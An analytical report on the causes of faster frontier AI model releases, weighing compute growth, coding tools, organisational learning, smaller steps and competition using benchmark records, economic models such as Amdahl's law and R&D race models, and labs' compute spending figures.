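Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) use a slower measure in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. They needed a realistic release schedule for a simulation of the benchmark industry, so they calculated how often each lab had beaten its own best score on 20 benchmarks between 2023 and 2026. For each benchmark, they averaged the time between a lab's own records. They left out benchmarks that receive new entries almost continuously and stopped counting on three others once the leading models could hardly improve.

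| Lab | Median months between advances | Mean months between advances | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.57 | 4.39 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 2.88 | 3.08 | 17 |
| xAI | 3.03 | 2.94 | 8 |
| Google | 3.58 | 3.86 | 17 |
| Meta | 4.75 | 5.21 | 9 |

The typical gap was similar across types of skill, from about two and a half months for reasoning to just over three for general indices. These gaps are longer than the labs' 2026 release intervals. Many releases may bring no advance on a given test, but the averages also include 2023 and 2024, when releases were much rarer, and testers do not run every model on every benchmark. Dave and colleagues count even the smallest rise as an advance, so their figures don't measure whether the steps have shrunk.

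### How long a lead lasts

Competition could give labs a reason to release smaller steps. GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days. In Epoch AI's analysis up to June 2026, the next-longest lead was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1, and the median lead since GPT-4 was about seven weeks. Tunguz (2026) puts the average lead at 41 days.

A delay matters more when a lab's lead is short. If rivals keep to their own dates, a lab that launches three weeks late loses 6% of a 352-day lead but 43% of a 49-day one. The six-week delay that Anthropic's chief executive announced in November would erase most of a median lead.

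Short leads are partly a result of frequent releases, however, because labs also beat their own records. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models contains 12 changes of leader between September 2024 and June 2026. In seven of them, one OpenAI model replaced another. Four OpenAI models in turn held the record for 216 days, from 16 April to 18 November 2025. Counting each model's lead separately therefore makes OpenAI's position look much less secure than it was.

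Some changes at the top are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI's June version of the index put GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5. In the September version, Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models, and counts any score above the previous best as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the jumps between leaders now come faster but are smaller than those of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. The scores support this mainly because o1 made a large jump of six points. The next five changes of leader averaged 1.5 points, and the six after that averaged 2. Gains from record-setting models have not shrunk since early 2025, so the smaller steps must come mostly from releases that don't set a record.

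Users do notice when one company's model overtakes another's. The software developer Simon Willison recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was widely considered the best model at the start of November 2025. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 Codex Max and Claude Opus 4.5 then took the lead in turn that month, and Opus 4.5 held it for about two more months.

Market share changes more slowly than model rankings. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that Google took consumer users from OpenAI after Gemini models overtook OpenAI's, and that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business revenue by the spring of 2026 after its coding tool became popular. Both shifts took months, and Anthropic's depended on a successful product as well as its model's rank.

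### How quickly customers switch

If customers moved to the best model within weeks, a lab that launched late would lose revenue as well as prestige. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that lets software developers send requests to many labs' models. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports Vercel's finding that models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old.

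If use of a model declined exponentially at that rate, the share left after t days would be 2^(−t/42), or about 8% after five months. Tunguz gives a comparable range for customers, with between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% staying with a model for five months. He estimates that ordinary software companies keep roughly 90%.

New models can also gain users quickly. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) records that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, was among the gateway's most used two weeks after its release. Vercel later reported that DeepSeek rose from under 1% of the gateway's tokens in April to second place in July. The index found no loyalty to particular labs among users of freely downloadable models, and the heaviest workloads used more than 30 models on average.

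Part of this apparent switching is growth in traffic. The gateway's token volume rose by 29% in June 2026. At that rate, 40% of traffic (1 − 1/1.29²) would be new after two months. That share could be on recent models because new projects start with them, even if no existing customer changed models.

Surveys of larger companies show much slower switching. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Only 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who needed more than a month. For 13%, the switch was almost as simple as changing a setting.

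Developers probably choose a gateway to switch models easily, so Vercel's customers are likely to move to new models faster than most, but even they keep some old ones. In mid-November, Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* showed 10.2% of teams using Claude Haiku 4.5, then 13 months old, and 9.6% using Opus 5.5, then seven weeks old.

Many customers do not buy the leading model. Tunguz calculates that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter, another gateway, go to models behind the frontier. The six most popular of these perform about 77% as well as the best models and cost 2.5% as much as Fable 5. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that cheap, freely downloadable models accounted for 73% of the gateway's tokens in one week of November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier.

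Models that customers can't download still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, and Anthropic alone received 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway in June. Frontier labs therefore have a lot of revenue to protect, but they compete for it on price and reliability as well as on having the newest model.

### Shipping sooner or building faster

A lab that decides to launch each model sooner does not permanently shorten its release interval. The interval between two releases is

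interval = (f₂ − f₁) + (d₂ − d₁)

where f₁ and f₂ are the dates on which the lab finishes the two models, and d₁ and d₂ are the delays before it releases them. Suppose a lab finishes a model every 100 days and holds each one for 60 days. Under pressure from a rival, it cuts the delay to 10 days. The next release comes only 50 days after the last, but the one after that takes 100 days again. To keep releasing every 50 days, the lab would have to cut the delay by another 50 days each time, and it has only 10 left.

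Earlier launches alone can't explain a decline that lasted from 2024 to 2026. Competition could have a lasting effect if it led labs to release intermediate versions, sell models they would once have kept internal, or spend more on development. The fall in points per release best fits labs releasing intermediate versions. It doesn't show that competition was the reason, because a lab without rivals might also prefer small updates to earn revenue and learn from users sooner.

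The best evidence would be the date on which each model became available inside the lab. If those dates have moved closer together as fast as the release dates, labs are finishing models more often. If only the delay between internal availability and release has shrunk, labs are just releasing each model sooner after it is finished. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes a common way to measure how fast each company's models improve, would ideally use internal dates for this reason. It uses release dates instead because companies don't always publish the internal ones, and it warns that a company could delay a release to influence the result.

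Executives' explanations are less reliable, and Sam Altman's vary. His remark to CNBC about the summer break concerns only the cluster of launches in September 2026. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), from the same month, he argues that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. That is a claim about how OpenAI should behave and doesn't establish what set the launch dates.

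Altman said on a podcast, as reported by 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, that OpenAI had tried to do too much in 2025. It had expanded into consumer apps and media partly because it feared that revenue wouldn't grow fast enough to pay for its computing power. Once that fear had passed, the company cut back to concentrate on its models. This could free staff and chips for model development, so that OpenAI could build more models and not just launch them earlier.

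GPT-5.2 is the clearest case in which a rival seems to have affected a release date. OpenAI released it 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 29 days after GPT-5.1. It nevertheless gained 3.7 points on Epoch AI's index, the largest of the six steps between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could hardly have developed an improvement of that size in three weeks, so it had probably done most of the work before Google's launch. The next interval was nearly twice as long, at 56 days. The formula predicts this pattern when a lab brings one release forward without building any faster.

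## Economic models: what each explanation predicts

The capability data suggest that labs are improving their models faster than in 2023 and also splitting the improvements into more releases. Economic models help show what could have sped up this improvement, and they make the explanations specific enough to check against the labs' records.

### How much time better tools can save

Tools speed up only part of a project, so the rest limits the overall gain. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, made this argument about computers that split a calculation among many processors. The formula now called Amdahl's law applies just as well to building a model.

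Suppose a model takes time T to develop and coding takes up a fraction p of that time. Everything else takes (1 − p)T. If a tool makes coding s times faster, coding takes pT/s, and the whole project takes (1 − p)T + pT/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is 40% of development time and becomes 8 times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1/(0.6 + 0.05), or about 1.5. A ten-month project would take six and a half months. Even instant coding would give a speed-up of only 1.67, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same law to scientific research and calculates that making 40% of the work 90 times faster speeds up the whole by only about 65%.

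Solving the formula for the share of development time that tools affect gives a rough test of the tools explanation. If a lab always has the same number of models in progress, Little's law implies that its release interval falls by the same factor as its development time. By Segreto's count, the average interval fell by a factor of 2.9 at OpenAI and 4 at Anthropic between 2024 and 2026. For tools alone to explain this, the work they affect would have to take up at least 66% of development time at OpenAI and 75% at Anthropic, even if they eliminated that work entirely. If they made it 8 times faster instead, the shares would have to be 75% and 86%. Coding alone is unlikely to take up that much of the schedule, since training runs last for weeks or months.

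The fraction p refers to calendar time. Engineers write a lot of code during long training runs, and writing that code faster doesn't bring the release forward. The effect on release intervals is even weaker when projects overlap, because faster post-training and testing don't shorten the interval if pretraining is still the longest stage.

The share of work that tools can speed up also changes. In the 40% example, coding shrinks to under 8% of the new, shorter schedule, and slower tasks such as code review, which became a bottleneck at Anthropic, take up more of it. Agents can also learn to do more kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models AI research labour becoming cheaper to run and the share of tasks that only humans can do getting smaller. The second change raises the maximum speed-up. If agents could help with 70% of the work instead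 of 40%, the maximum would double from 1.67 to 3.33.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) pairs Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law, the observation that people often use faster computers to tackle bigger problems. Similarly, a lab with faster engineers might test more ideas for each model instead of releasing it sooner. Each release would then be a larger step, but the interval between releases would stay the same.

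The same paper uses Brooks's law, which says that communication overhead rises with the square of team size. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and twenty people form 190, so doubling the staff doesn't halve the time a project takes. Agents that let ten people do the work of twenty could save some of this coordination as well as coding time, although someone has to coordinate the agents.

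### Whether labour can replace compute

In Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the effect of AI on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks slow down the whole process. Amdahl's law fixes the third factor by assuming that extra speed in one task can't make up for slowness in another, but in real research it sometimes can. For example, a lab short of chips can have its researchers think longer and run fewer, better-chosen experiments.

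Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, combines them:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour (including any that agents provide) and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

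If K and L both start at 1 and the lab spends efficiently, γ equals compute's share of research spending. The economist Parker Whitfill, citing a press report, puts OpenAI's 2024 spending at $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes γ about 0.59. The table shows how much research effort would rise with this γ if agents multiplied the lab's labour while its compute stayed fixed.

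| Elasticity σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (strong substitutes) | 1.4 | 3.8 | 27 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unless σ is close to zero, its value makes little difference when labour only doubles, but it matters a great deal when labour rises a hundredfold. If labour and compute are strong substitutes, better tools alone can keep speeding up research. If they are complements, the lab soon reaches a ceiling that only more compute can raise. In the row for σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/(γ/K + (1 − γ)/L), which is Amdahl's law when K stays at 1, with p = 1 − γ and s = L.

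Complementarity also limits the gains from buying more chips, because they are of little use without people or agents to plan experiments for them. It makes the causes harder to separate, too. Suppose the inputs are perfect complements, so that the scarcer one determines research effort. A lab quadruples its compute, doubles its staff and gives them agents that double each person's output. Research effort rises fourfold. Without the agents it would have doubled, and without the extra compute it wouldn't have risen at all. Measured by how much lower research effort would be without each, agents account for half of the final level and compute for three-quarters, a total of 125%.

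### Estimates from lab data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to study whether AI systems that do AI research could set off runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips. The value of σ also affects how much coding agents can speed up a lab today.

Their method relies on prices. If wages rise relative to the cost of compute, a lab that can easily replace people with compute will do so. For a lab that keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula above leads to

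ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of human staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year between 2014 and 2024, and they let the constant differ between labs. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

The estimate treats a unit of research compute as equally useful in every year. However, larger models may need larger experiments. A test that taught researchers something about a 2019 model may be too small to tell them much about a 2024 one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for:

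E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, x is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of substitution, σ, of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

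The two versions reach different conclusions because they measure the price of compute differently. Over the decade, labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. One version uses the price of a single calculation, which fell sharply relative to wages. Buyers who spend more in total on something that has become cheaper are usually substituting it for something else, so this version suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because models grew so quickly. Labs that spend a growing share on something that has become more expensive probably can't do without it, which suggests that compute and researchers are complements. Which version applies depends on whether researchers need calculations or full-size experiments.

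Whitfill and Wu also varied the data and the way they measured prices:

| Data | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All labs and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The headline raw-compute estimate is less secure than it looks. It falls just below 1 with a different measure of compute prices, and with data from 2020 onwards it is too imprecise to rule out that the inputs are complements. More fundamentally, adjusting for the size of the labs' models changes the estimate completely, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure.

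The near-frontier result looks more consistent but depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year. An incorrect ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but they acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if it changed over time, because they in effect assumed a constant number of frontier experiments. Every figure in that column relies on this assumption, so their agreement is weak support for the result.

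Neither version fully accounts for the possibility that labs bought more compute because larger models worked better, whatever chips cost. The data also predate the wide use of coding agents, and Whitfill accepts that σ may not be constant over time. If σ fell below 1 as labs added more AI labour, agents could speed up research for a while and then stop helping much.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's observation that complementarity is common in other parts of the economy, which is a reason to expect some in AI research too. When Hugging Face developed SmolLM3, small experiments were enough to reject bad ideas, but good ones needed longer tests. Careful researchers can therefore save some compute, but probably not most of it.

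### What economists added in 2026

There is still no reliable estimate of σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. It suggests that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

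Cunningham and colleagues estimate something related: whether AI models speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. That requires

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the rise in research effort is a fraction, so 10% counts as 0.1. The 6.5 comes from the past relationship between training compute and index scores. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a lab needs to reach a given level of ability. It has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and compute, so the return is about 1. Each extra index point would therefore have to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

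Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at around 9% per point, by spreading a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but also that the return per point is rising. Below the 15% threshold, tools can still shorten release intervals, but they can't keep progress accelerating by themselves.

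A return to research of about 1 is also a problem for the compute explanation. At that return, efficiency roughly triples each year if inputs triple each year, so steady growth in inputs produces steady progress. Compute could explain faster progress only if it had grown faster than before, or if labs had moved more of it to the work that was holding them up. Steady growth in compute could still shorten release intervals if labs used it to run more projects at once.

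Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, likewise find mixed evidence on compute. They think the answer depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and may get better at this.

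They also discuss a limit set more by time than by labour or compute. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and extra researchers can't make it finish sooner. Labs can work around this by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, as they do for point releases. Smaller steps may therefore partly be a response to slow pretraining. If so, better tools could increase the number of point releases, and the smaller-steps and tools explanations would both be partly right.

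### Why more resources don't shorten every step

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models treat research as too easy to divide up. They assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. He gives the example of a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do this, because someone has to identify improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

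AI research has similar sequences, because a training run consists of calculations that depend on earlier ones. More chips of the same kind allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment requires faster chips or other technical advances. Researchers and agents also have to divide the work without repeating it, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Trammell treats this ability as a separate input, which he calls parallelisation technology. Software that coordinates teams of agents is an example.

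In terms of Little's law, spending more therefore does more to increase the number of models in progress than to reduce the months each one takes. If compute is the main cause of shorter release intervals, labs' records should show more projects running at once, with less change in how long each takes. A large fall in development time would suggest better tools, more experience or less ambitious models.

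### How rivals affect spending and speed

Competition can change how fast labs build models as well as when they launch them. Economists study this with race models, in which several firms work on the same invention and the first to succeed wins the whole prize.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, analysed a race between n identical firms. Each firm makes a single payment, x, at the start. Its chance of success at any moment, h(x), rises with what it has paid, and on average it would take 1/h(x) to succeed. The firms' chances add up, so the expected time to the first success is

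1 / (n × h(x))

Each new rival makes the others less likely to win, so they spend less. The first success still comes sooner, because the new rival more than makes up for their lower spending.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed how firms pay. In their version each firm spends x per period until someone wins, in addition to any fixed cost, F, at the start. Its expected profit is

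(V × h(x) − x) / (a + h(x) + r) − F

where V is the prize, a is the rivals' combined chance of success and r is the interest rate. More rivals make a larger, which reduces the firm's expected winnings but also its expected running costs, since the race will end sooner. In this version, each firm responds to more rivals by spending more.

A worked example shows the difference. Assume that a firm's chance of success rises with the square root of its spending, and ignore interest and fixed costs. With two firms in the race, let each need 24 months on average and spend 100 units. Solving each model for four firms gives:

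| Race | Spending per firm | A firm's own expected time | Expected time to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 100 | 24 months | 12 months |
| Four firms, Loury | 75 | 28 months | 7 months |
| Four firms, Lee and Wilde | 165 | 19 months | 5 months |

In both models, new rivals make the first success come sooner, but in Loury's each firm becomes slower. His model could explain a shorter gap between releases across the industry, but not the shorter intervals at OpenAI and Anthropic individually. Lee and Wilde's model could explain both. Their assumption that costs continue for as long as the work does also seems closer to a lab's situation, since labs pay wages and cloud computing bills throughout. Long data centre contracts are more like the upfront payment in Loury's model.

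Both models simplify the AI industry a great deal. They describe one race with one winner, while AI labs compete repeatedly and the losers still sell their AI models. They also hold the prize fixed. A larger prize makes firms spend more even if no new rival appears, so the growth in AI spending since 2023 could reflect higher expected revenue as much as stronger competition. Finally, both models leave out organisational learning, because they assume that a firm that has worked for two years is no closer to finishing than one that started yesterday.

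In race models, competition speeds up development by raising spending. If the same is true of AI labs, competition and compute are part of the same explanation, because competition increases spending on compute, which then shortens the intervals between releases. Higher spending can keep intervals short for as long as it lasts, whereas launching models earlier cannot.

### Where the predictions differ

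Comparisons between labs are most useful when a lab has a lot of compute but little experience, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from about 400,000 a year earlier. Anthropic probably had over a million and was likely growing faster. Both labs had also built many models by then, so compute and learning explain their short intervals equally well. xAI is a better test because it had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s but only a few years of experience.

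On a learning curve, the time needed to build a model falls by the same percentage each time a lab doubles the number it has built. Other things equal, an experienced lab should therefore be faster than a new one, but the new lab should be improving more quickly because it needs to build fewer models to double its total.

Cases where a lab loses an input could distinguish the explanations more clearly, but release dates are slow to show the effect. A lab that loses half its chips may still release models on schedule for months, because those models were already in progress. Losing coding agents should affect engineers' daily work almost at once.

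The table sets out what to expect if each explanation were the main one.

| Explanation | Labs that should speed up most | Stages that should shrink | Capability gain per release | If the lab loses the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | Labs whose compute is growing fastest | Queues for experiments, and training that can use more chips; the number of projects should also rise | Steady or larger, since the lab can also train larger models | Experiments slow at once; releases thin out months later |
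| Better tools | Labs that adopt capable agents earliest and most widely | Coding, debugging, data preparation and evaluation, but not a training run that is going well | Steady or larger | Engineering slows within days, even with the same staff and chips |
| Organisational learning | New labs, for each model they add; experienced labs should still be faster overall | All stages, especially time lost to failed runs and poor experiments | Steady or larger | Short losses of chips or agents leave the knowledge intact; departures of experienced staff and long breaks do lasting harm |
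| Smaller steps | Labs that move furthest from new base models to point releases | None; most releases simply skip pretraining | Falls roughly in line with the interval | A return to large releases brings back the old interval |
| Competition | Labs whose closest rivals are catching up | Testing and the wait before launch; earlier stages only if spending rises | Smaller if labs launch unfinished work; steady or larger if they spend more | If rivals fall behind, launches slip first and spending may fall later |

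## Spending and compute records: the case for capital

More compute could shorten release intervals by speeding up training runs or by letting labs run more experiments or develop more models at once. The records suggest that labs used their new chips mainly to carry out larger training runs, run more experiments and serve more customers, and did little to shorten training runs.

### Whether labs shortened their training runs

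The length of a training run in days is

days = C ÷ (N × P × U × 86,400)

where C is the number of operations the run needs, N is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, U is utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice) and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 29 days on 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation. Twice as many chips would finish it in about 14 and a half days if utilisation stayed the same. The gain is usually smaller, because chips have to exchange results and spend more time idle while they wait for data as their number grows. If utilisation fell to 35%, the larger cluster would need about 16 and a half days.

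Labs could have used their new chips this way, but they mostly trained bigger models. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI for six large language models and adds the average speed of each run.

| Model | Published | Training compute (operations) | Length in days | Operations per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 | 0.02 × 10²⁴ |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 | 0.04 × 10²⁴ |
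| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 | 0.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 0.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 | 0.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |

Grok 3's training run was about 18 times as fast as GPT-4's. At that speed, xAI could have trained a model of GPT-4's size in under six days. It instead chose a run 17 times larger, which took 90 days.

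Training runs have generally become longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at release. Longer runs account for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The largest runs since GPT-4 have mostly stayed close to three months, so the growth may have slowed, but these data show no move towards shorter runs.

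Runs can't keep getting longer, because a lab that starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose these improve together by a factor of e^g each year, and the lab has a fixed finishing date. A run that lasts t years then delivers an amount of useful compute proportional to

t × e^(−gt)

which is highest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. That makes g about 1.4 and the best length about 8.6 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length would be under six months. Faster research would thus lower the ceiling on the length of a run even if a lab bought no chips, but three-month runs are still well below it.

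These data cover few frontier models after early 2025, so they miss most of the period when releases came weeks apart. They also include little about post-training runs, which produce most point releases. Labs may have shortened their main training runs, their post-training runs or both since then. GPT-5, which had a smaller training budget than GPT-4.5, may have needed a shorter run.

Even a much shorter training run might not bring a release forward by much. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 from about May to September 2024, but the company didn't release it until February 2025. Halving the run would have saved about two of the nine months between the start of training and the release.

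If training runs take three months, a lab can release a model about every six weeks only by overlapping runs or releasing several models from one base. A lab that pretrained a new base model for every release would have two runs in progress on average. The leading labs have enough chips for that, at least if they accept smaller runs. A run of GPT-4's size and length needs about 6,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that a lab with a million H100s could do dozens of such runs at once. No lab publishes how many runs it has under way.

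### What R&D compute buys

Spending records give more support to the idea that compute speeds up experiments. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press accounts of documents OpenAI showed investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Adding training gives about $5 billion for R&D, compared with about $2 billion for serving customers.

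Epoch AI then estimated what OpenAI had paid for the final training runs of the models it released. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of those ranges give about $390 million. The total for all released models was about $500 million, a tenth of R&D compute spending.

The estimate relies on second-hand figures, including projections for the last quarter of 2024. The two-year assumption has a limited effect. If OpenAI had spread the research cost over three years, total R&D compute would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would fall to 8%.

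Denain and Wu made the same comparison for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For most models, they estimated the cost of the final run as

cost = operations ÷ (P × U × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The utilisation and the price were unknown, so the calculation was repeated 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. Each period of spending was matched with models released a quarter later, because a company pays for most of a model's development months before the release.

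| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure is the least certain because one video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, the share is about 12%. The percentages also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If OpenAI's other R&D work used chips half as efficiently as its final runs, the final runs would still make up only about 18% of its R&D computation.

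At all three companies, more than three-quarters of R&D compute spending went to work other than final training runs, so an extra billion dollars would probably pay mostly for more experiments. This can shorten development when researchers are waiting for chips. If a team has 60 one-week tests and can run ten at a time, it needs six weeks, but twice as many chips would cut that to three. The extra chips save no time if each test depends on the result of the previous one.

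Experiments also require more compute than they used to. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining techniques found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the techniques that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled each year. A lab whose R&D compute only doubles in a year can therefore run no more of these large experiments than before, though it can run many more small ones. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, but most of them may have been small.

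Companies behind the frontier could in theory avoid some of this spending, because they can see which ideas worked for the leaders. If they do, final training runs should make up a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

### How fast spending has grown

According to OpenAI, the electrical power of the data centres it uses rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing capacity grew faster, quadrupling in each of those two years for a 17-fold increase overall, because newer chips do more work per watt. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 cloud computing bill at $16 billion. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much.

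Anthropic's accounts are more detailed because it has applied to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US regulators require before such a sale, on 26 October and updated it a week later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based on the updated filing, puts this expense at $9.9 billion for the third quarter and $18.8 billion for the first nine months, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025.

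In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports an estimate, based on the filing, that less than a third of Anthropic's first-half compute bill went on serving customers. If the rest was all R&D, Anthropic spent at least $6 billion on R&D compute in those six months. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts the figure for all of 2025 at $4.1 billion.

Growth in compute spending also picked up during 2026. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second, before the $9.9 billion in the third. From the second quarter to the third, revenue grew by 47%, while compute spending grew by nearly 78%.

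Some of the increase came from higher prices. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, at higher prices than in its long-term contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames this purchase for the company's swing from a $974 million operating profit to a loss. But Sacra also lists about $2 billion of charges for matching donations in the quarter, without which Anthropic would have made a profit, so the purchase is only part of the explanation. Still, a company that pays extra for chips it can use immediately must be short of them. The purchase is equally consistent with a shortage of compute for research and a shortage of compute for serving customers.

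Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895 billion. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, nearly 1.8 times its annualised third-quarter spending. Contracts for later years can't have affected any release so far, since most of the chips aren't running yet.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. The supply of chips may now be a tighter limit than money. By May 2026, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

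### How concentrated compute is

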